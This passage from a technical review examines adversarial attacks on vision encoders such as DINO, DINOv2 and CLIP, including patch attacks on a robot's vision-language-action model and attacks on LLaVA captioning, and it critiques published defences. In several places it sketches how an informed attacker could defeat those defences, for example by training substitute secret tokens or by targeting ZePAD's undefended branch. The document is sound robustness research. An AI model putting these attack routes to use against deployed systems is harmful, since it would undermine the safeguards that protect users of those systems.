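½ · ‖ f(x) − f₀(x) ‖₂² + ½ · ‖ f(x ⊕ δ) − f₀(x) ‖₂²

where f₀ is the original encoder and x ⊕ δ is the image with the patch pasted in. This resembles FARE with an added penalty on clean drift, but the loss covers the patch tokens that the language model receives. Training keeps optimising the patch alongside the encoder and restarts it from random noise every 1,000 iterations, so that the encoder does not adapt to one particular pattern.

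Besides their own attack, Xu and colleagues tested two existing ones that maximise errors in the robot's actions. UADA pushes the model's action outputs as far as possible from the correct ones, and UPA pushes the arm's movement in the wrong direction. The experiment therefore changes the attack's objective as well as the patch. The table gives the share of simulated tasks the robot failed, averaged over four sets of ten tasks.

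| Patch | Original encoder (%) | Fine-tuned encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Embedding-space attack | 100.0 | 65.8 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |

Fine-tuning made random patches almost harmless and reduced failures under all three attacks. Training against an embedding-space attack therefore partly protected the robot from attacks on the task itself, and it failed less often under UPA than under the attack used in training. The benefit was smaller against UADA and nearly vanished on the longest tasks, where failures fell only from 99.6% to 97.4%.

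Even these gains may be overstated. Xu and colleagues do not specify in their description of the tests whether they optimised new patches against the fine-tuned encoder. If they reused patches made for the original encoder, new ones could do much more damage. This happened with FARE, whose encoder resisted attacks made for the original CLIP but not attacks made for FARE itself.

Some defences against patches may also work against ℓ∞ noise. A vision transformer divides every image along the same grid, and an attacker tunes the perturbation to that grid. Earlier researchers found that shifting the image by a few pixels weakens adversarial patches because they no longer line up with the grid. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* applies this idea to ℓ∞ noise on a frozen DINOv2, taking the median score over several shifted copies. It also uses a small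 network to correct the patch tokens, so we cannot tell from the overall improvement how much the shifts contribute.

### Corruptions that nobody optimised

Unlike attacks, blur, noise and fog are not optimised to do the most harm, so a model can be robust to them without having any adversarial robustness. Jiang and Singh tested a classifier designed for natural corruptions. It was 91.1% accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but its accuracy was zero when an attacker could choose among six unseen attacks. RAMP scored 75.5% and 26.1% in the same two tests.

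DINOv2 shows a similar contrast. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on ImageNet classification with corruptions, coloured geometric masks, pasted objects and artistic versions of the images, none of which used the models' gradients. The largest DINOv2 did best, misclassifying an average of only 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly before the changes. But the largest DINOv2 tested in *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* kept only 3.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255.

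Self-supervision may not explain DINOv2's good result. The changes had an average success rate of 28.4% against self-supervised models and 34.3% against supervised ones, but the models also differed in size and training data. Across all 36 models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 13.4 percentage points lower. Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that the type of training mattered little compared with model size and careful data selection.

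They also fine-tuned three supervised ResNet-50 networks on masked images. The networks became robust to masks of new shapes but not to masks in new colours. Protection against one kind of visible change can therefore fail against other changes of the same kind.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, looked for the reason inside a network. They took a ViT-B/16 trained with labels and fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur, which removes fine detail, or Gaussian noise, which adds it. Despite the paper's title, the corruptions were random rather than adversarial. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely changed accuracy on noisy images. Training on noise also barely changed accuracy on blurred images. Accuracy on clean images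 hardly changed in either case.

Learning to handle one corruption therefore did not help with the other, but the two did not conflict as ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks do. With only 1,000 test images, the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of a point or two.

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Gao and colleagues applied the final classifier to the CLS token at each layer. The correct class tended to emerge at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned networks than in the original ones. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last layer. These break a network's internal vectors down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then measured how similar the active features were for a clean image and its blurred copy. The distribution of this similarity was almost the same as in the original network, though it should have shifted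 upwards if fine-tuning had taught the network to represent both images in the same way.

The improvement may therefore have come largely from changes in how the last layer and the classifier used existing features. If so, it would be of limited use to a developer who attaches a new head to the encoder, because replacing the old classifier would lose part of the gain. Gao and colleagues did not test this by training new heads, and their network and corruptions both differ from those in the DINO benchmark.

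## Training against a task's loss, or against several losses

Embedding-space training does not use the task head. An alternative is to fine-tune on attacks that increase one task's loss and hope that the protection carries over to other tasks. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from CLIP, which was trained with captions and whose text encoder provides a ready-made classification head. DINO has no text encoder, so these results apply to purely self-supervised encoders only by analogy. The only direct test on DINO trained the head and kept the encoder frozen.

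### Class names as the target

TeCoA, the labelled method that FARE's developers used for comparison, comes from Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It computes a score for each class k and a cross-entropy loss:

s_k = cos( f(x), g(t_k) )

loss = − log [ exp(s_y/τ) / Σₖ exp(s_k/τ) ]

where g is CLIP's text encoder, t_k is a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog", y is the correct class and τ is a constant. TeCoA runs ordinary adversarial training on this loss, updating the image encoder and keeping the text encoder frozen.

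Across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in fine-tuning, TeCoA raised average accuracy under attack by more than 31 points. Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which learns extra inputs for the encoder and leaves its weights unchanged. Prompt tuning worked better than fine-tuning the weights when training used no text, but worse when training used class names.

TeCoA's loss, like any classification loss, responds to only some directions in the embedding. With the 80 object categories of the COCO dataset, it responds to at most 79 of the larger CLIP encoder's 768 dimensions, and another task's head might use the rest. FARE's loss responds to all of them, so it should transfer better, especially when the fine-tuning dataset has few classes.

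Two papers compare the methods on datasets not used for fine-tuning. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 datasets, with a budget of 1/255 in both training and testing. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 11, with a training budget of 4/255. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, without an attack and under a task-specific attack.

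| Fine-tuning images | Encoder | Attack budget | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 43.1 → 26.0 | 58.7 → 17.9 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 53.6 → 31.3 | 58.3 → 30.9 |
| COCO | ViT-L/14 | 2/255 | 40.4 → 26.9 | 58.3 → 37.7 |
| COCO | ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | 40.4 → 16.5 | 58.3 → 21.6 |

Neither method transfers better in every case. TeCoA did clearly better on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide, and FARE did clearly better on COCO. On ImageNet they were almost level, as they were in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests at 4/255. TeCoA kept a larger share of its clean accuracy in every row, so FARE led on COCO only because its clean accuracy was higher.

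The number of classes does not explain the pattern, since TeCoA did best relative to FARE with 200 classes rather than 1,000. FARE seems to depend more on the images. Its accuracy under attack was 13 points lower after ten passes through Tiny-ImageNet's 100,000 training images than after one pass through ImageNet, which is about the same amount of training. COCO is a poor test of TeCoA because TeCoA needs one correct class per image and COCO's photographs usually show several objects. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the class for each photograph.

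FARE's advantage was larger in captioning. Wang and colleagues put the COCO-trained encoders into LLaVA and attacked the language model's output. At 4/255, the average captioning score was 20.9 with TeCoA and 30.6 with FARE, and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets was 21.3% with TeCoA and 23.6% with FARE. Much of the difference was again present without an attack, when the captioning scores were 64.7 and 82.7. Clean accuracy fell most on questions about text in the image, from 45.3% with the original encoder to 26.4% with FARE and 17.0% with TeCoA, probably because training on COCO's object names doesn't require the encoder to preserve the shapes of letters. At 8/255, however, TeCoA was slightly ahead in question answering, with 16.0% against FARE's 15.2%.

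### Attacks tied to one wording

The effect of a task-specific attack on CLIP depends on how the class is described. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used PGD to lower the similarity between photographs of six kinds of animal and the sentence "A photo of a {label}". They then scored the attacked images with two methods that use more detailed descriptions. CuPL compares the image with descriptions written by a language model, such as one that likens a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill. WCA compares cropped parts of the image with similar descriptions. The attack lowered the original score for every image, but lowered the CuPL score for only 64.8% of them and the WCA score for only 28.6%. Some images matched their class better after the attack.

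These percentages count falls in similarity, which don't always produce wrong answers, because an image can match its own class less well and still match it better than any other. The WCA figure also mixes two effects, because WCA disturbs the perturbation by cropping the image and also changes what the image is compared with. CuPL is the fairer test because it changes only the text, and the attack still lowered the score in almost two thirds of cases there.

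Zhang, Huang and colleagues concluded that encoders trained on such attacks end up less robust, and proposed SAFT to correct this:

1. A language model writes several descriptions of each class.
2. CLIP's text encoder compares each description with the class name, and the method keeps the five closest. This is meant to remove invented details, such as a dog with wings.
3. PGD looks for the perturbation that most reduces the average cosine similarity between the image and the five descriptions.
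4. Training updates the image encoder to raise that average again.

SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that also trains the encoder to attend to the parts of an attacked image that match the class name, so TGA-ZSR is the right baseline. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 15 unseen datasets with a budget of 1/255. PMG-AFT, explained below, combines several losses.

| Method | Tiny-ImageNet: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | ImageNet: clean | PGD |
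|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 53.6 | 31.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.4 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 55.0 | 32.8 |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 62.4 | 29.0 |
| SAFT | 55.3 | 35.4 | 30.1 | 63.1 | 30.8 |

When trained on Tiny-ImageNet, SAFT beat TGA-ZSR by 3.9 points under PGD but by only 1.2 under AutoAttack. When trained on ImageNet, it was slightly less robust than TeCoA, but its clean accuracy was almost ten points higher. All the encoders trained on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 did badly when attacked at 4/255, where SAFT scored 8.7% and TeCoA 2.3%. On the larger ViT-L/14, SAFT led FARE by ten points under attack, but the results table lists identical clean and attacked accuracy for three datasets, which is probably a copying error.

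It is doubtful that richer wording explains SAFT's gains. Let u be the image embedding and d₁ to d₅ the description embeddings, all scaled to length 1. The average similarity is then

(u · d₁ + … + u · d₅) / 5 = u · (d₁ + … + d₅) / 5

so the five descriptions act as a single vector, their mean. The attack still targets one linear head, though perhaps one whose directions represent the classes better. An encoder could satisfy this loss while remaining vulnerable to an attack on any one description.

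Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tested SAFT and TGA-ZSR on 12 sentence templates that neither had used in training, such as "a sketch of a {label}". SAFT scored 4.8 to 7.0 points higher than TGA-ZSR on each of them, but it also scored 6.4 points higher on the familiar template. TGA-ZSR, which was trained with one template, scored at most about three points lower on any new template than on the familiar one. Training on a single wording had therefore not tied the encoder's robustness closely to that wording.

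The number of descriptions had an erratic effect. Averaged over Tiny-ImageNet and three other datasets, SAFT's accuracy under attack was 50.3% with one description, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. TGA-ZSR averaged 47.1% on the same datasets, which was higher than SAFT's accuracy for half of the ten numbers tried. Five descriptions were chosen for SAFT from these results, so the main comparison probably favours it.

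### Adding the original encoder to the loss

TeCoA's low clean accuracy suggests that the encoder forgets what its training classes do not require. PMG-AFT, introduced by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, tries to prevent this with two extra terms:

loss = CE( P(x′), y ) + KL( P(x′) ‖ P₀(x′) ) + KL( P(x′) ‖ P(x) )

P and P₀ are the class probabilities from the encoder being trained and from the frozen original encoder. CE is TeCoA's cross-entropy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second term keeps the trained encoder's probabilities for the attacked image close to the original encoder's probabilities for that image, and the third keeps them close to the trained encoder's own probabilities for the clean image. PGD uses only the first term to make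 the attacked images.

The ablation adds one term at a time and shows that the extra terms have different effects. The figures are averages over Tiny-ImageNet, which was used for fine-tuning, and 15 other datasets.

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only (TeCoA) | 47.0 | 27.0 |
| With the original encoder's answers | 58.3 | 28.4 |
| With the clean image's answers as well | 55.7 | 32.0 |

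The loss term using the original encoder's outputs mainly restored clean accuracy, and the term comparing against the clean image mainly added robustness. But the test attack was only ten steps of PGD at 1/255, which left the original CLIP with 17.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 1.7% for the original CLIP, 17.9% for PMG-AFT and 10.3% for TeCoA, which means that much of the robustness measured with PGD was not real.

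Zhang, Huang and colleagues' retest supports only part of the result. PMG-AFT again beat TeCoA under AutoAttack, but by three points instead of nearly eight. Its clean accuracy was almost six points below TeCoA's when both used Tiny-ImageNet. The two research groups used different learning rates, which may partly explain why their results differ.

The 2024 experiments also replaced the comparison of probabilities with the Euclidean distance between embeddings. Accuracy under attack fell to 22.9%, lower than TeCoA's. FARE succeeded with the same distance, but its target is the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. PMG-AFT used that encoder's embedding of the attacked image, which the perturbation may already have corrupted.

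### Embeddings and captions together

Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning, or DAFT, uses the clean embedding as its target. It was developed by some of the same researchers and is the closest existing test of Kowalczuk and colleagues' proposal to train against several kinds of attack. For an attacked image x′, its loss is

max( cos(f(x′), c⁻) − cos(f(x′), c⁺) + 0.2, 0 ) + 0.5 · ‖ f(x′) − f₀(x) ‖₂²

In the first term, c⁺ is the text embedding of the image's own caption, and c⁻ is the embedding of the other caption in the batch most similar to the attacked image. The term is zero when the attacked image's cosine similarity to c⁺ is at least 0.2 higher than its similarity to c⁻. If the two similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, the difference is 0.05 and the term is 0.15. The second term is FARE's loss. The attack maximises the whole loss, and training minimises it.

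Wang and colleagues tested classification with the first two attacks of AutoAttack, at 100 steps each. For captioning and question answering, they ran a 100-step attack in low numerical precision, then one in higher precision on the images where the first had failed. The table shows their ablation at 2/255.

| Training loss | Classification (%) | Captioning score | Question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
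| Captions only | 33.7 | 30.1 | 24.2 |
| Embedding distance only (FARE) | 37.7 | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| Both (DAFT) | 38.9 | 41.5 | 30.1 |
| Class labels instead of captions | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.9 |

The embedding distance accounts for nearly all of the robustness, and captions add only one to two and a half points. Wang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. Still, DAFT kept a lead of similar size over FARE at 4/255 and 8/255, with slightly lower clean scores.

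The three figures in the last row are identical to those for PMG-AFT elsewhere in the paper. If the row is PMG-AFT, it differs in its loss as well as its text, because PMG-AFT does not use FARE's loss, so the apparent harm from class labels may have another cause. It is also puzzling that classification accuracy fell to 0.2% when c⁻ was the least similar caption instead of the most similar. FARE's term alone gives 37.7%, so adding an easily satisfied second term should not have removed all robustness.

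Captions may add so little partly because the caption term is much smaller than the second term. The caption term cannot exceed 2.2, while the second term uses embeddings that are not scaled to a fixed length. In earlier tests of FARE on ImageNet, the squared distance at 4/255 was about 82, which would make the second term about 41. If the distances in DAFT were similar, its attack was mostly an embedding-space attack. Making a separate attack for each loss, as in training against several norms, would avoid this but require another PGD run per image.

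Other researchers have also moved from class labels to fuller text. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, used high-quality descriptions to guide adversarial fine-tuning. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that TeCoA weakens the encoder by matching every image of a class to the same sentence, so that two breeds of dog have the same target if both are labelled "dog". They fine-tuned on a million images and texts from the web, using CLIP's original contrastive loss, and outperformed earlier methods on 14 datasets. They also added penalties to keep the output for an attacked image close to the original encoder's output and to the output for the clean image. Penalties on probabilities improved robustness, while penalties on embeddings preserved clean accuracy.

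### Training only the head

A developer could leave the encoder unchanged and train only the head on attacked images. Rando, Naimi and colleagues tried this on the small DINO encoder in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022). They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The head received 1,536 numbers, made up of the CLS tokens from the encoder's last four layers. An ordinary linear head classified 97.3% of clean images correctly, but none of the images attacked using PGD with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255).

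A linear head did not learn well from attacked images, so Rando and colleagues used one with three hidden layers. They used PGD to attack the encoder and the current head together throughout training. The defence worked at very small attack budgets but collapsed at larger ones. A map of the embeddings showed that attacks with a budget of 0.03 had moved images into a region where the classes were no longer separable.

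Training the head alone can change which directions in the embedding the head relies on, but it cannot reduce how far an attack moves the embedding. If allowed perturbations can give a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bird the same embedding, no head can classify both perturbed images correctly. Such overlaps are probably common on an undefended encoder, since the targeted attacks described earlier could bring an image's embedding close to that of a chosen image from another class.

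In a second experiment, Rando and colleagues trained a head on a mixture of clean images and images attacked to fool a fixed, separate classifier. They tested it on eight attacks, all of which targeted undefended models rather than the new head. Average accuracy over these attacks rose from 24.0% to 87.3%, which looks much better than the first experiment's result, and clean accuracy fell by only four points. The head was more accurate on images attacked with PGD at 0.03 (98.7%) than on clean ones (93.3%), which suggests that it had learned to recognise traces of that attack. They left attacks on the defended system to future work, so only the first experiment measures robustness to an attacker who knows about the head.

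### A separate defence for every task

Training against a task's loss helps with that task. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, for example, TeCoA outperformed FARE on TeCoA's training set. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest robust tuning for each intended task, which would aim for this advantage on all of them.

Adversarially fine-tuning a small encoder takes modest computing power. In tests by Wang and colleagues on two RTX 3090 graphics cards, an epoch of Tiny-ImageNet took 234 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, 551 with TeCoA and 849 with PMG-AFT, so ten epochs of PMG-AFT took under two and a half hours. SAFT needed about 40% more time per epoch than TGA-ZSR and nearly twice the memory. Larger encoders need more computing, and DINOv3 has almost 80 times as many parameters as a base-size vision transformer. The amount of computing also grows with the number of tasks, which is why Wang and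 colleagues call tuning a model for each task unscalable.

Running the tuned models may use more computing resources than training them. A robot that uses one frozen encoder for classification, segmentation and depth processes each camera image once and passes the result to three heads. If each task has its own tuned encoder, the robot must store three encoders and process every image three times.

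Training one encoder against all three losses would keep a single encoder pass, but it would probably require a separate attack for each loss. Adding a fourth task later would mean fine-tuning the encoder again, which could shift the embeddings and force developers to retrain the existing heads.

Tuning an encoder for known tasks can also make it worse at others. After TeCoA training on COCO, CLIP's clean accuracy averaged over 11 other datasets fell from 76.4% to 40.4%. On Stanford Cars, which requires telling car models apart, it fell from 78.6% to 20.3% after TeCoA training and to 61.9% after FARE training. This loss matters a great deal for an encoder meant to serve many tasks, but hardly at all for a system that will only ever do one, where robust tuning may well be the best choice. None of these studies tested segmentation or depth, so the size of the loss there is unknown.

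*Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains CLIP on attacked images from the start instead of fine-tuning it, using attacks that try to match each image to the wrong text. It reports that short adversarial tuning on ImageNet greatly reduces accuracy on clean images, while its own encoder stays accurate and makes LLaVA more robust. Tasks can still share one encoder, but repeating pretraining with attacks takes far more compute than the fine-tuning methods, and the attacks require captions.

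For DINO, a compromise that needs less compute would be to fine-tune the encoder once in embedding space and then train each task's head on attacked images. The first step would shrink the embedding shifts that head-only training could not withstand, and the second would make each head rely less on directions that remain easy to exploit. All tasks would still share one encoder, so adding a task would not affect the others. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this combination.

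## Defences tested with attacks that ignore them

Mirroring an image from left to right is enough to stop some attacks on DINOv2. Belousov and colleagues used an embedding-space attack to cut the small version's mean average precision in image retrieval from 84.5 to 0.5. When they flipped each attacked image before passing it to the encoder, the score rose to 82.0, close to the 85.5 for flipped clean images. But flipping doesn't make the encoder less vulnerable, because an attacker who expected it could flip the image, attack the flipped copy and flip the result back.

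PGD tunes a perturbation to one network. A defence changes that network or its input, so a perturbation made beforehand may fail merely because it no longer fits. Suppose the margin of the correct class is 1 and depends on 1,000 pixel values, with a gradient of size 0.05 for each. An attack at 8/255 moves every value in the direction that lowers the margin, cutting it by 1,000 × 0.05 × 8/255, or 1.57. Now suppose a defence reverses the sign of 40% of the gradients without changing their sizes. The old perturbation now lowers the margin through 600 values and raises it through the other 400, so it cuts the margin by only 0.31 and fails. A new perturbation made for the defended network would again cut the margin by 1.57 and succeed.

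Retraining for other reasons can have the same effect. Pulfer and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean images stopped most ready-made attacks on DINOv2. A defence tested only with ready-made attacks may seem to resist both embedding-space and task-specific attacks, because neither was designed against it. The DINO encoder fine-tuned with DeACL apparently faced a harder test, with both attacks targeting the defended network, and its results against the two diverged.

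### Ten secret tokens

*Robustness Tokens* protects DINOv2 without changing its weights. The defender learns ten extra vectors, r, and adds them to the image's own tokens at the input. Through attention, the ten vectors influence the whole network. Training chooses r to maximise

cos( f([r, x]), f(x) ) + cos( f([r, x′]), f(x) )

where f is the original encoder, [r, x] is the image with the extra tokens and x′ is an attacked image. The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images where they were. The second pulls the embedding of an attacked image back to that of the clean one. Both terms cover the CLS token and the patch tokens.

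The attacked images come from 30 steps of PGD in embedding space, with a budget of 8/255 and a PSNR of at least 40 decibels. All these attacks run f without the extra tokens, so the tokens learn to undo attacks on the original encoder. Training does not include a search for perturbations that work once the tokens are in place. DeACL and FARE instead use min-max training, where the attack changes along with the defence.

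The tests used the same setup. The table shows results for the base version of DINOv2, with accuracy measured on ImageNet and mIoU on ADE20k.

| Measure | Original encoder | With ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Clean mIoU (%) | 45.1 | 45.0 |
| Cosine similarity under the embedding-space attack | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy under task-specific PGD (%) | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| mIoU under task-specific PGD (%) | 3.1 | 23.4 |
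| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | 0.9 | 46.4 |

One round of training in embedding space brought gains against both types of attack on two tasks. These gains don't establish the broad protection that DeACL failed to give DINO, because all four attacks targeted the original encoder. *Robustness Tokens* calls the attacks white-box because the attacker has the encoder's weights and training data, though not the tokens. A white-box attacker in the usual sense would have the tokens too.

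Running AutoAttack doesn't solve this problem. AutoAttack normally tries its next attack on an image only if the previous ones have failed. Because the undefended encoder fails on almost every attacked image, the first attack would have succeeded on most of them, and the later ones, including the gradient-free Square Attack, would hardly have run. The 46.4% figure therefore mostly measures how well the tokens undo another gradient attack on the original DINOv2.

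FARE's encoder resisted attacks made for the original CLIP but not attacks made for itself. The tokens might do worse, since their training never involved attacks on the defended model, or they might do better. This is easy to test because the tokens are ordinary inputs and the network remains differentiable, so PGD only needs to include the tokens when it computes the gradient.

The tokens are meant to stay secret, and an attacker without them can't run that test. A secret can be a legitimate part of a defence, as a password is, provided that an attacker can't easily make a substitute. *Robustness Tokens* acknowledges that an attacker might train their own tokens to build a better attack. Each training run would need only about 200 steps on batches of eight images, or 1,600 images and roughly 6,200 gradient computations in total. The paper argues that the attacker would not know how many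 tokens the defender uses, how they were trained or which layers they are in.

That uncertainty may not help much. A single token corrected most of the change in the embedding's direction, and using more than ten helped little or not at all. If many different sets of tokens have the same effect, an attacker without the defender's exact set could train several sets and look for a perturbation that works against all of them. A simple experiment would be to train two sets from different random starts, attack the encoder with one set in place, and measure accuracy with the other.

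### What the tokens repair

*Robustness Tokens* also offers an explanation of why the tokens work. Large transformers contain a few internal values, called massive activations, that are far bigger than the rest. Earlier research found that these values act as a constant bias in the attention layers and that setting them to zero damages the model. The paper records the largest value at each layer of three large vision transformers for one image and its attacked copy.

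The attack made the massive activations much smaller in DINOv2 and in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Adding the tokens returned them to normal in DINOv2 and seemed to push them above normal in OpenCLIP. In DeiT-III, a transformer trained with labels, the attack instead increased the largest value, mainly in the last few layers. The tokens reduced the difference between the clean and attacked image in all three models.

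This evidence comes from one image per model, and it shows that the activations and the embeddings recover together, but not that one causes the other. The tokens also help small transformers, although these lack massive activations. Even if the explanation were correct, it would give little reassurance, because suppressing massive activations may be the easiest way to disrupt the original encoder, and an attacker would look for another way once the tokens block it.

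### Gen-AF

Two related defences protect against attackers who have the public encoder but don't know the downstream task. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* introduced Gen-AF, a two-stage defence for developers who fine-tune the whole encoder for a classification task. Gen-AF came partly from the group behind the AdvEncoder attack.

1. The developer trains the encoder and classifier on attacked images, with a learning rate 50 times lower for the encoder so that it forgets less. A penalty keeps the distances between the outputs for different attacked images similar to those between their clean versions.
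2. The developer disturbs the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much the loss on attacked images rises. The 20% of layers that matter least are then trained further on clean images, while the rest stay fixed.

The published algorithm uses PGD to generate all the attacked training images before the first stage begins. As with the tokens, the attacks are not updated as the model changes.

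The main tests cover 600 combinations of ResNet-18 encoder, task and attack. The five attacks are universal perturbations with a budget of 10/255, including AdvEncoder and the one by Ban and Dong. The attacker prepares them on the public encoder, usually with images from another dataset. Further tests use perturbations made on different encoders. The attacker does not use the gradients of the finished classifier in any of these experiments.

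A comparison with other training methods shows how little we can learn from such attacks. It uses a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for STL-10. PGD-AT is the basic form of adversarial training, and MART and TRADES are variants of it. The last row shows a later method, explained below.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Lowest accuracy under five attacks (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
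| PGD-AT | 22.2 | 19.0 | 86 |
| MART | 42.8 | 42.2 | 99 |
| TRADES | 50.8 | 50.4 | 99 |
| Gen-AF | 68.7 | 62.3 | 91 |
| ZePAD | 82.1 | 72.1 | 88 |

Gen-AF appears 12 points more robust than TRADES, but the attacks barely affected the TRADES model. With a MoCo encoder, TRADES scored slightly higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The methods rank in the same order under attack as they do on clean images. Gen-AF's higher clean accuracy is useful, but these perturbations are too weak to show which network is most robust. The comparison also lacks a network fully retrained on clean images alone, which would show how much of the protection comes from changing the weights.

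The Gen-AF paper also applies distortions such as blur to images before they reach the defended classifier, to protect it from AdvEncoder's visible patches. With both defences, the classifier recognised more than 90% of the traffic signs in the test. Here too, the attacker had prepared the patches on the public encoder, without using the distortions or the fine-tuned weights.

### ZePAD

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* introduced ZePAD, which aims to avoid separate adversarial fine-tuning for each task. It combines three encoders. Two are public encoders, pretrained with different self-supervised methods and then fine-tuned on attacked images. The defender trains the third on local clean images only. Each has its own classification head, and ZePAD averages their answers using weights proportional to

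c = m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

where m is the highest probability that the head gives to any class. More confident branches therefore count for more. The idea is that networks are most confident on images like those they were trained on, so the third branch should dominate on clean images and the other two on attacked ones.

ZePAD did well against the same five universal attacks. For a DINO encoder pretrained on ImageNet and used on STL-10, it raised accuracy under the AdvEncoder attack from 33.7% to 70.2%, and clean accuracy from 64.4% to 80.8%. It also improved image retrieval, the only non-classification task in the experiments.

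Much of the gain came without adversarial training. In an ablation on animal photographs, an undefended DINO encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 was 35.5% accurate under attack. Combining three encoders without fine-tuning any of them on attacked images raised this to 59.4%, and the full method reached 74.7%. The attacker had optimised the perturbation for only one of the three encoders, so adding the other two weakened its effect. Adding them would help much less against an attacker who optimised for all three.

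In the experiments labelled "white-box", the attacker knows both public encoders and their pretraining data, but the description doesn't give the attacker the local encoder, the heads or the weighting rule. ZePAD was more accurate against this attacker than against the less informed one on four of the six tasks. Extra knowledge should make an attack stronger, so the result suggests that the attack made poor use of it, although the comparison isn't exact because the two sets of experiments used different pairs of encoders. No reported attack used the gradients of the whole system.

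The obvious target for such an attack is the local branch, which has had no adversarial training. Suppose that the two fine-tuned branches favour the correct class with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, while an attack makes the local branch favour a wrong class with a probability of 0.99. The values of c are then 0.81, 0.50 and 4.31, so the local branch gets 77% of the weight and the combined answer is wrong. A task-specific attack is designed to raise the probability of a wrong class in this way. Universal perturbations made on other encoders lower the local branch's confidence, but an attack aimed at that branch need not, although the attacker would first have to obtain the encoder or train a good substitute.

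ZePAD's weighting rule adds little to the measured robustness. In a test on five encoders, accuracy under attack was 77.7% with the rule and 75.8% with a plain average of the three branches.

ZePAD's developers also criticise Gen-AF for cutting clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%, but those figures come from different encoders. In the Gen-AF results, 82.0% is for a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and 68.7% is for one pretrained on ImageNet. The undefended ImageNet encoder scored 62.8%, so Gen-AF raised its clean accuracy by about six points.

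### Dithering, and an attacker who expects it

The filter proposed by Belousov and colleagues reduces the number of colours in the image and leaves the encoder unchanged. It uses Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a method from printing that visits the pixels in order, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it has not yet visited. Belousov and colleagues did test the filter against an attacker who knew about it.

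With three levels, the permitted values are 0, 127.5 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, which is 27.5 too high. The pixel to its right receives 7/16 of the correction and goes down by 12. If that pixel was 70, it becomes 58 and rounds to 0 instead of 127.5. This process roughly preserves an area's average colour but breaks up the fine pattern that carries an attack. An optional Gaussian blur then smooths the speckles.

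Besides PGD, the tests used SIA, an attack designed to keep working when the image is changed. At each step, SIA makes several copies of the image, applies random changes such as resizing, rotation and noise to blocks of each copy, and averages the gradients. The table gives the small DINOv2's percentage accuracy on PascalVOC with an attack budget of 3/255. The attacker expected the dithering only in the last column.

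| Filter | Clean | PGD | SIA | Informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – |
| Blur alone | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| 3 levels | 91.7 | 87.8 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| 3 levels and blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| 4 levels | 93.3 | 84.8 | 55.4 | 45.9 |
| 4 levels and blur | 90.8 | 89.5 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 8 levels | 93.7 | 56.5 | 6.4 | – |

How effective a filter appears depends on the attack, even when the attacker knows nothing about the filter. Dithering to eight levels looks partly effective against PGD but almost useless against SIA. The result for JPEG compression falls from 52.7% under PGD to 2.8% under SIA. Mirroring restored nearly all of the retrieval score under PGD but left a score of only 4.0 under SIA.

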